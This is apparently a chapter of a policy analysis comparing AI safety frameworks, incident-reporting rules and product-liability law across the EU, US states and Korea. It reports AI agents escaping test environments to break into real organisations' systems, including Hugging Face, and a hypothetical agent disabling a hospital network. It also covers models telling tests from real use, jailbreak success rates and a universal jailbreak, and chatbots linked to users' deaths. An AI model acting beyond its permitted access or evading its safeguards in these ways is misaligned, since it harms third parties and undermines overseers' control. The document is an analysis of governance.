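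A developer can also choose which of its documents contains the promise. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. It also kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) calls "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks". To enforce the Responsible Scaling Policy, an official would first have to argue that it also counts as a framework under the statute. The ban on misleading statements is easier to use here because it applies wherever the company makes the statement.

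New York's amended RAISE Act largely follows California's law and requires both a published safety policy and transparency reports on models. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further by barring developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". That limit was vague, but companies did not set it themselves. The amended law dropped it. Illinois's SB 315 is similar to the other two, but under it outside auditors will routinely check whether a company did what it promised.

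### From a threshold to a release

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, when it was using version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It published enough about the model for readers to follow one danger through all the steps.

The policy set its threshold at models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use biological weapons. Models past that threshold needed a package of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3.

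*System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (Anthropic, 2025) describes one of the main tests, a trial in which 28 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Eight had only the internet, ten also had Opus 4 without its safeguards, and ten had a smaller model, Sonnet 4. Graders scored the plans against a list of the key steps.

| Group | Average score | Compared with internet only |
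|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| With Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.7 times |
| With Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.5 times |

Anthropic had estimated that an improvement of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that five times would add significant risk. Based on the average scores, the improvement with Opus 4 was below 2.8 times, but the groups were small. If both averages were off by their full margins in opposite directions, the true improvement could be as low as 1.3 times (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 times (76 ÷ 12). Those are extremes, but researchers could not reliably distinguish an acceptable model from a dangerous one with a trial of this size.

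Anthropic concluded from this and other tests that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it released the model with the ASL-3 protections as a precaution. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models might meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons.

The most important safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, smaller models that read the conversation and block dangerous exchanges. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested an earlier version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), using 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also increased refusals of harmless requests slightly and added about 24 percent to the cost of running the model.

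At a success rate of 4.4 percent, someone who made 50 independent attempts to get a dangerous answer would have about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once. That is a serious risk when the subject is weapons of mass destruction, but a single answer isn't enough to build one. If a project needed 20 dangerous answers, the person would have to make about 450 attempts, which gives the company many opportunities to notice and close the account. A universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question, is a greater danger. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version in February 2025, one participant found such a method within days.

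The weakest part of the record is the final step, where Anthropic judged its safeguards good enough. Its policy set a threshold for when the model needed stronger safeguards, but no number for how well those safeguards had to work. Outsiders could read the averages and the description of the classifiers, but not the full plans or grading criteria, which would be dangerous to publish. They also could not estimate the chance of an attack, because building a working weapon takes much more than a better written plan.

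The policy has since changed a great deal. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has chapters on a safety roadmap and on Risk Reports, while the safety levels appear in an appendix of notes. *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* explains that the company publishes these reports every three to six months, covering its models' capabilities, possible threats and safeguards, and that outside experts review them under certain conditions. The reports give more information than a single threshold and can show how several weak safeguards work together, but they also make it harder for a reader to identify the result that would have stopped a release.

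### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. It separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

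The central objection to safety frameworks is that a company has the most reason to change a limit when obeying it is expensive, which is also when the limit is most useful. Anthropic's revision of its scaling policy shows this clearly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the revision broke promises "that many people relied upon when making important decisions". An employee who joined because of the commitment to pause, for example, cannot recover the years spent at the company. Mowshowitz also writes that the new policy's basic design principle is flexibility.

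There had been smaller changes before. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4 and had to meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic may have had good technical reasons, but it will find it hard to persuade anyone that the timing was a coincidence.

GovAI defends the February revision, with reservations. Its researchers think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that the company won't follow in practice. They also say that whether the change does good depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. The point about honesty is right, because if Anthropic's leaders had privately decided that they would never pause alone, a published promise to do so would have misled officials who were deciding whether they needed a law. But the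 promise may still have influenced the company's choices while its leaders meant it.

Anthropic has also added some outside control. It says version 3.2 of its framework, from April 2026, lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. These reviewers can expose a bad argument. But the trust, which can choose most of the company's directors, is still part of Anthropic's own governance, and its new powers don't include a veto over releases.

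California's SB 53 would not have prevented the change, because it lets a developer alter its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer must comply with whatever the framework contains at the time. That duty may even encourage weaker promises, since a company's lawyers will ask why it should risk a penalty for a commitment that no statute required. The Korean guideline has no release limit that a company could lower. Only the EU gives officials a clear basis for objecting to the substance of a new limit, because its duty to mitigate systemic risk applies whatever the framework contains.

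### Whether officials could set the limit

Defenders of self-set limits reply that regulators don't know enough to do better. The Opus 4 trial supports them. If the developer, with full access, could not tell whether the model had crossed the threshold, an official writing a rule two years earlier would have had little chance of choosing the right number. Anthropic now acknowledges growing uncertainty in measuring biological capabilities. Bengio and colleagues add that some models can distinguish tests from real use, so a fixed test could miss what it was meant to find. They call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

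Regulators in other fields set numerical limits on the risk of disaster. Under US aviation guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can work with that figure because they know how often pumps and computers fail. Nobody has comparable data on attacks by novices using chatbots. A legal limit of one attack in a million years would only lead developers to multiply guessed probabilities until the result fell below the limit.

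But the argument from ignorance is weaker than its supporters claim. A developer knows more than an official about what its model can do, but not about how much danger the public should accept. Officials could set that limit without predicting the technology, by specifying what a developer must do when it is uncertain about a danger. For example, if a developer cannot rule out that its model would give novices serious help, officials could require an independent team to spend a set number of hours attacking the safeguards, and bar release until the developer has fixed every universal jailbreak the team finds. The rule would need frequent revision and would not catch every danger, but it would set a minimum that no company could lower by itself.

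A common minimum would also answer the best argument for Anthropic's change, which is that one company's pause does little good if its rivals continue, and may do harm if they are less careful. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every framework has such a clause, the least careful developer can end up setting the standard for all of them. No company can prevent this alone, but a legislature can, at least among the companies that sell in its market.

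The other defence is that publication lets outsiders check the framework. This partly worked in February 2026, when critics noticed the missing commitment at once and published detailed objections within days, but they could not reverse the change. The defence also applies mainly to the American states, since Korean developers file their results with a ministry and European ones publish little. Checking the tests behind a framework is also much harder than reading it, because the checks require access to a model without safeguards and to people qualified to handle dangerous biology.

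Outsiders would have more influence if they learned of a weaker limit before it took effect. California now lets a developer wait up to 30 days after a change to publish it. The legislature could instead require 30 days' notice before any change that lowers a threshold or removes a safeguard, with an exception for urgent security fixes. The developer could still make the change, but employees, customers and the attorney general would have a month to object, and no company could relax a standard eight days before releasing the model that had to meet it.

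## Reporting safety incidents

Officials can check whether a company reported an incident on time more easily than they can check almost any other safety duty. They only have to compare when the company learned of the incident with when it filed the report, and they don't have to judge what risk is acceptable. But a company can argue that the event wasn't legally an incident, or that it didn't yet know enough for the deadline to start running, and the regimes differ on both points.

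### Triggers and deadlines

| Regime | What triggers a report | Who reports | Deadline | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea (draft notice) | An AI malfunction or similar cause that infringes someone's life, body or fundamental rights, or seriously harms public safety | Operator covered by Article 32 | 24 hours after becoming aware; further reports 7 and 15 days after the first | Ministry of Science and ICT |
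| EU, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Provider | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority where it happened |
| EU Code of Practice, models with systemic risk | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Model provider | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other harms | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
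| California | Loss of control, or theft of or tampering with weights, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Frontier developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York | Largely as in California | Large frontier developer | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services |

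Only some of these deadlines are binding today. The Korean deadlines come from the unfinished notice on Article 32, as quoted by the Business Software Alliance, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Code is voluntary, and the binding rule behind it requires reports only "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

The EU's incident-reporting rule for high-risk systems is Article 73 of the AI Act. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the rule's start date as 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus has since postponed the rules on high-risk systems, so Article 73 probably won't cover any systems before December 2027.

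The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 on 26 September 2025. It planned to have a final version ready for August 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), but none appears to have followed. Companies can use the draft to plan, but it could still change.

The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) clarifies the vaguest terms. A disruption is irreversible if, for example, it destroys patient records that nobody can reconstruct. A breach of fundamental rights is reportable only if it is significant and large-scale. An AI system can cause harm indirectly, as when its wrong analysis of a scan leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. If a provider doesn't yet know whether a disruption is irreversible, it should send an incomplete report within the two-day deadline and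 add to it later.

### A hospital network, hour by hour

Suppose an AI agent that a developer is testing gets out of its test environment at 9 a.m. on a Monday and disrupts a hospital's network. Doctors switch to paper and ambulances take new patients elsewhere. The developer learns of this at 9 a.m. on Wednesday, when a customer that also works for the hospital recognises the agent's activity and calls. On Friday morning the hospital tells the developer that a patient died because the disruption delayed her treatment. The network stays down until Sunday.

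The table places the hospital in each jurisdiction in turn. It assumes that every rule is in force, the model meets all the thresholds, and the developer is a large company that has signed the EU Code.

| Hours | Event | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Monday, 9 a.m.) | The agent disrupts the network | None from the developer |
| 24 | | EU: the hospital's own early warning under cybersecurity law |
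| 48 (Wednesday) | The customer calls | None yet; the clocks in Korea and under the EU Code probably start |
| 60 | Engineers confirm from their logs that the agent was theirs | None; both clocks have started by now |
| 72 (Thursday) | | Korea: first report |
| 96 (Friday) | The developer learns of the death | EU Code: report, if the disruption is irreversible |
| 120 (Saturday) | The network is still down | California: urgent notice, if other patients are in imminent danger |
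| 168 (Monday) | | EU Code: report of a cybersecurity breach; New York: report |
| 240 | | Korea: second report |
| 432 | | Korea: final report |
| 456 | | California: ordinary report |

The Korean ministry would receive the final report a day before California's ordinary deadline for a first report. Most of that difference comes from how the laws define a reportable incident. In California and New York, the developer probably doesn't have to report anything until Friday, because developers must report losing control of a model only if the loss of control kills or injures someone. If every patient had reached another hospital safely, the developer might never have had to report that its agent shut down a hospital's network for six days. It would have had to report the agent's escape only if the agent had deceived it in a way that increased the risk of catastrophe.

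Article 73 isn't in the timeline because it covers high-risk systems on the EU market, and this agent was still in testing. If the cause had been an emergency triage tool the hospital had bought, the hospital would have had to inform the provider immediately, which means within 24 hours under the draft guidance. The provider's reporting deadlines would have started when it became aware of the incident.

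In the EU, the hospital's early warning would reach the authorities a day before the developer heard anything. But the hospital could report only that its network was down, since it wouldn't know whose agent was responsible, or perhaps even that an agent was involved. The developer has that information in its logs, so it should preserve them before changing anything. Article 73 forbids a provider to alter a system in a way that could hamper the investigation without first telling the authorities. The same precaution is sensible under the other regimes.

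### The dispute over Korea's 24 hours

The Business Software Alliance objects to the Korean draft's vague definitions, its short deadlines, and duties that may fall on companies that don't know about the incident. The Alliance's warning about reports of trivial errors conflicts with its statement that reportable incidents must clearly meet a high threshold of severity. The draft supports both readings because it applies the word "serious" to public safety but not to infringements of a person's rights.

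The Alliance also finds it unclear whether the 24 hours start when a company suspects an incident, reasonably believes one has occurred, or confirms it. In the hospital case, the choice between the customer's call and the engineers' confirmation moves the deadline by only 12 hours, but in a slow investigation it could move the deadline by weeks. The Alliance wants the 24 hours to start at confirmation, which would prevent false alarms but also reward a company for investigating slowly. Reasonable belief would be a better starting point if the company can withdraw a report that turns out to be wrong.

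According to the Alliance, Korea's 24-hour deadline is inconsistent with the rules in the EU and California, where the ordinary deadline is 15 days. But California also requires a report within 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger. EU cybersecurity law requires hospitals and other essential services to give an early warning within 24 hours, followed by a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within another month. Korea's first deadline is therefore fairly ordinary for an emergency, but the draft applies it to every incident.

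The Alliance is more persuasive about the final report, which must explain the cause, measure the harm, describe how the company removed the remaining risk, and set out a plan to prevent a repeat. Fifteen days may be too short to find out why an agent behaved as it did, and the engineers who write the report are often also needed to fix the problem. But the Alliance's alternative, "as soon as practicable", would be very hard to enforce. The EU Code has a better arrangement, with updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

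The draft also doesn't specify which company in the supply chain must report. A developer whose model runs on a customer's machines may hear of an accident only if the customer mentions it. A deadline that starts when the developer learns of an accident protects it from liability for not reporting one it didn't know about, but doesn't ensure that anyone reports the accident. Korea could require the company that runs the system to alert the developer within a day, as the EU draft does.

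After an incident at one hospital, early notice lets an official warn other hospitals and tell the first one whom to call. For this purpose, the first report needs only a few lines, covering details such as what happened, which system was involved, whether it is still running, and whom to contact. A company can write that in an hour without knowing the cause.

### What companies disclosed in 2026

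On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an AI agent but did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had left their test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

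OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. According to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a test.

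The dates in Anthropic's account are a good argument for early disclosure. The first incident happened in April, and nobody at the company noticed for about three months. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

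Those dates also show a weakness in every deadline in the first table. The time limit starts when the company becomes aware of an incident, so it doesn't start if the company never looks. Regulators could fix this by requiring developers to check the records of risky tests within a fixed time, or by starting the time limit when a reasonably careful company would have noticed the incident.

OpenAI filed a report on the Hugging Face incident with the EU's AI Office, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that it had not reported two other incidents from May. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. In the other, independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it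 couldn't confirm the rest.

Accounts of these filings conflict. On 7 September, a Commission spokesman answering questions about the German website said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026). Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, took that report to be about the website. Euractiv's later account is more likely to be right because it distinguishes the three incidents. The Commission hasn't disclosed when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met this simple duty on time.

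OpenAI may have had no duty to report the website incident. Nobody was hurt, and Constantin notes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026) that the Code sets no deadline for an event of this kind. On 16 September OpenAI published further cases of unexpected behaviour by its models and announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster.

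Even the Hugging Face incident may fall outside the AI Act, which exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the exemption probably applies. MLex (2026) notes that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so it may not cover escaped agents. But the Act defines such testing as gathering data about a system outside the laboratory, which hardly describes an accidental escape, so Küsters's reading is probably better. This is a poor result, because the victim suffers the same harm whether or not the model is on sale. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, and Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that it is still studying their answers.

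Most of these events were probably not reportable under California's definition, since none of the companies described any deaths or injuries. From 2027, the state must publish an anonymised summary of reported incidents each year. If developers report only what the statute requires, the first summary could omit the best-known AI incidents of 2026.

### How much goes unreported

Hospitals have decades of experience with incident reporting, but their reporting systems miss most of the harm to patients. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department compared medical records with staff reports and found that the systems had captured about 14 percent of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff had mostly not realised that the missing events were reportable, which is a strong argument for the specific definitions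 that the Business Software Alliance wants.

Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) found an even lower rate in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured*. They reviewed the records of 795 patients at three American hospitals and identified 393 adverse events. The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had recorded four of them.

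Aviation has a better reputation for reporting incidents, but its reporting had to improve to earn it. A 2009 study for the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the agency's database captured 39 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife in 2004–2008, up from 20 percent in the early 1990s. Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 incident reports in a year when a report could get them punished. In 2001, Denmark made reporting compulsory but confidential, and protected those who reported from punishment. Controllers filed about 980 reports in the following year, according to Nørbjerg's *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003). The increase was presumably due mainly to fuller reporting, not more incidents.

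American pilots can send safety reports to NASA instead of the regulator, and NASA removes the names. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the regulator normally waives the penalty. AI developers get much less protection. Under the EU Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the Commission can still investigate and fine the company that sent it.

A full waiver makes more sense for near misses, such as an agent that leaves its test environment but is stopped before it harms anyone. It would be too generous to a company whose agent shut down a hospital. Hennis notes that signatories to the Code must consider near misses when they reassess their risks, but don't have to report them. Regulators could require confidential reports of near misses and promise not to fine companies for what they disclose, while keeping the penalties for concealing real harm.

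AI developers also have an advantage over hospitals because their systems can record almost everything an agent does. Researchers found the missing hospital events by reading a sample of patient records, and an auditor could do the same with agents' logs. If the auditor found ten reportable events in the sample and the company had reported only two of them, officials would know that the company was missing or withholding most of its incidents.

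## Meeting product-safety and product-liability law

A company that sells AI must also obey product-safety and product-liability law, which are older than the AI statutes. Product-safety law sets conditions for selling a product, and officials enforce it through inspections, recalls and fines. Product-liability law lets people injured by a defective product sue the manufacturer for compensation. A company that puts a chatbot in a teddy bear can have duties under all three.

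### Safety before sale

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation covers consumer products that have no EU safety law of their own, as well as risks that product-specific laws leave out. Hodge, a business journalist, reports that any product that uses AI now needs a safety assessment for its entire lifespan, and that a company that tailors AI to its own needs may count as a manufacturer.

Under the regulation, anyone who substantially changes a product, even digitally, can become its manufacturer if the change increases the danger in a way the original assessment did not foresee. This test has no minimum amount of computation, unlike the EU's one-third test for fine-tuned models. A shop could become a toy's manufacturer by rewriting one line of the toy's standing instructions so that it discusses adult topics.

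The regulation clearly covers software inside a device. But it defines a product as "any item" and doesn't mention software, so lawyers can dispute whether it covers an app sold on its own.

Machinery, medical devices and toys have their own laws, which follow a common pattern. The manufacturer assesses the risks, tests the product, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. For riskier products, an independent testing organisation called a notified body must check the work first. Software that informs a diagnosis or treatment usually needs this check under the Medical Device Regulation, so most medical AI will be high-risk under the AI Act. A toy maker can do the whole assessment itself if harmonised standards cover all the toy's risks.

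The AI Act adds its high-risk requirements to these procedures instead of creating a separate procedure. When a notified body examines a heart monitor, it will also examine the risk management, training data and logs of the monitor's AI. The manufacturer can put everything in one technical file. These duties start on 2 August 2028. Under the Digital Omnibus, notified bodies that already check such products have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. By 1 August 2027, the Commission must publish guidelines on avoiding duplicate work.

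The Omnibus is less clear about manufacturers that assess their own products. They keep that option only if they follow harmonised standards, or the Commission's common specifications, for every AI requirement. Under the same paragraph, however, a safety component containing AI does not by itself force a manufacturer to use an outside assessor (a notified body). These rules are hard to reconcile where a standard is missing, so a cautious manufacturer should budget for a notified body.

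### Machinery after the Omnibus

Originally, both the AI Act and product law applied directly to factory robots, as with heart monitors. In 2026 the European Union moved machinery to Section B of the Act's Annex I, which already covered cars and aircraft, so the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must also reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reports.

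Robot makers will have one main law to follow instead of two. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, a manufacturer that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards will be presumed to comply with the Machinery Regulation too.

The move could weaken protection in two ways. First, the Commission must add "health and safety requirements", a phrase that covers physical injuries more clearly than privacy harms, such as a robot secretly filming workers, though it must also keep protection consistent with the AI Act. Second, only a few of the AI Act's provisions now apply to high-risk AI in machinery, and they do not include the duties to disclose AI and mark its output. Under a literal reading, a home robot could be exempt from disclosure rules that apply to a simple chatbot. Its manufacturer should not rely on this reading, because the robot's conversational software may count as a separate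 AI system.

The Commission proposed the same move for medical devices in December 2025, but the Omnibus left them where they were.

### Korea's exemptions

Korea avoids duplication with a simpler rule. If operators of high-impact AI in digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars or self-navigating ships comply with their own sector's law, they count as having met the corresponding duties in the AI Basic Act. A company whose software looks for tumours in scans therefore deals mainly with the medical regulator rather than the science ministry.

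The EU is more cautious than Korea. Before the Commission lifts a duty from a product that remains under the AI Act, it must find that the product's own law protects people at least as well. Korea's rule is easier to apply, but how well it protects people depends on what each sector's law covers. A car regulator will test the brakes, for example, but may have no rule about what the car's cameras record, which leaves that to privacy law. Korea's exemption also covers only the high-impact duties, so a medical chatbot would still have to tell users that it runs on generative AI.

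### Compensation after harm

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date. Products already on the market by then stay under the old rules, but a later update that substantially modifies one makes it a new product.

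The directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats an AI provider as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

An injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the destruction of personal files. It excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work, and companies cannot claim.

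Under the directive, privacy violations, discrimination and purely financial losses do not trigger liability by themselves. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand must therefore pay if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses their savings. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear losses caused by its AI agent. To recover such losses, a customer would have to rely on contract law or another national rule.

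A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers foreseeable misuse, the needs of the intended users and the product's ability to learn after sale. A company cannot avoid liability just by listing every possible danger, so a notice under the chat window that the AI makes mistakes is not enough to protect it.

### How a safety breach helps the claimant

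Proving a defect in a neural network could cost more than most injuries are worth. The directive therefore lets a claimant with a plausible case demand relevant evidence from the company. The court must limit the demand to what is necessary and protect trade secrets, but it can require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form. It must also presume some facts in the claimant's favour:

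| What the claimant or court establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence it had to disclose | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | Defect |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this harm | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever is likely |

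The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

The second row connects AI law to compensation. If the law requires a hospital's triage system to keep logs and it has none, a patient who received the wrong treatment can ask the court to presume that the system was defective. But the broken rule must be meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered. A chatbot provider that doesn't watermark its text as required breaks the AI Act, but that breach doesn't help a user harmed by the chatbot's advice to take a dangerous dose. Claimants also can't yet rely on the high-risk requirements, because the earliest apply only from December 2027.

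A manufacturer that met every safety rule can still be liable if its product was less safe than the public was entitled to expect, unless obeying the law caused the defect. It can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defence. For most products, a manufacturer can argue that the defect arose after sale, but it can't do so for software or updates that it still controls.

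Companies have a reason to keep alarming findings out of their risk registers, because a claimant's lawyer may later obtain the registers through disclosure. The most damaging document in court is one that identifies a danger but records no response to it. But missing records can also hurt the company, and a register that shows both the danger and what the company did about it is useful evidence for the defence.

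The directive leaves it unclear whether inaccurate advice can make a chatbot a defective product, because under its preamble information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), a case under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

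When a chatbot gives bad advice, the software that produced it is better viewed as the product, although the company could argue that the advice, like a newspaper's, is just information. A newspaper prints one mistake that an editor could have caught, but a chatbot can generate dangerous advice for any number of users because of how its developer trained and tested it. The preamble supports this view by making manufacturers responsible for products designed to develop unexpected behaviour. No court has yet had to decide the point under the new directive.

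### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped people suing under national rules that require proof of fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's breach of duty caused the AI's output. The proposal might have helped a job applicant rejected by biased software, whose loss the Product Liability Directive does not cover.

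The European Parliament debated AI liability again on 22 October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialists and Greens called for a new liability act. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," said the Green member Kim van Sparrentak. She wants the new act to cover testing and development too. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook.

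Kokalari's answer leaves out compensation for victims. The AI Act lets officials fine a company but doesn't make it compensate anyone. This gap is widest for AI that causes harm before release. In the earlier example of an agent that escapes from a test and disables a hospital, the hospital couldn't claim under the Product Liability Directive because it is an organisation. The dead patient's family could try, but the developer would answer that it had never put the agent on the market, which is a complete defence. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute similarly says that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when AI companies' experiments go wrong.

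### American lawsuits over chatbots

American product liability is mainly state law. A claimant typically argues that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, or that the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. In the first chatbot cases, the companies replied that a chatbot isn't a product.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, its founders, and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, follows the case through the court record. The defendants argued that the app was not a product and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all the claims.

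On 20 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its defects, such as an alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app". She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Her distinction resembles the EU's line between software and information. Both are easy to apply to a missing age check, which is clearly a design fault, but hard to apply to a design fault that works entirely through words, such as training a model to keep a lonely teenager talking.

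*Garcia* did not resolve that difficulty. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, and Garcia permanently dropped the case on 15 October. Three other families also settled their suits against Character Technologies. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October and is looking for a buyer. As of 25 October, Moen had found no court that had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

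Most of the new cases are against OpenAI. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued it in California for defective design and failure to warn. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts four more private injury suits filed there on 14 October 2026, after a dozen earlier ones from the same advocacy group. Many of the cases are now in a single coordinated proceeding. In a Florida case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

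Eight states also sued OpenAI on 14 October, following Florida's suit in June. Their main claim is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful. A state can win on that claim without proving that a chatbot is a product, so companies should check their advertising against their own test results. Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, the activity the European directive leaves out.

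Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used AI can't escape liability in California by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In American courts, a company's violation of a safety statute can also help prove that its product was defective, but only for the risks that the statute addresses. SB 53 addresses catastrophes, so it will rarely help a parent suing over a child's death. SB 243, the law on companion chatbots, is much more relevant and lets injured users sue directly.

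### Software under Korean product liability

Korea's Product Liability Act covers manufactured movable property. Korean civil law generally limits such property to physical objects, electricity and other controllable natural forces, so on the usual reading the Act doesn't cover software by itself. It does cover a robot vacuum cleaner, including its software. Someone harmed by a standalone chatbot would probably have to sue under ordinary tort law and prove that the company was at fault.

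The difference matters because the Act makes claims much easier to prove. Since 2018, a court can presume a defect if the harm happened in normal use, came from something the manufacturer alone controlled, and would not ordinarily happen without a defect. A chatbot user could often show all three, since the developer controls the model and the user sees only a text box. The National Assembly could extend the presumption to AI by adding software to the Act's definition of a product, as the EU has done.

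### A talking bear

In November 2025 the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund reported that Kumma, a talking bear sold with OpenAI's GPT-4o, told testers where to find knives and matches. The manufacturer, FoloToy, withdrew the bear from sale, and OpenAI suspended the company's access to its models.

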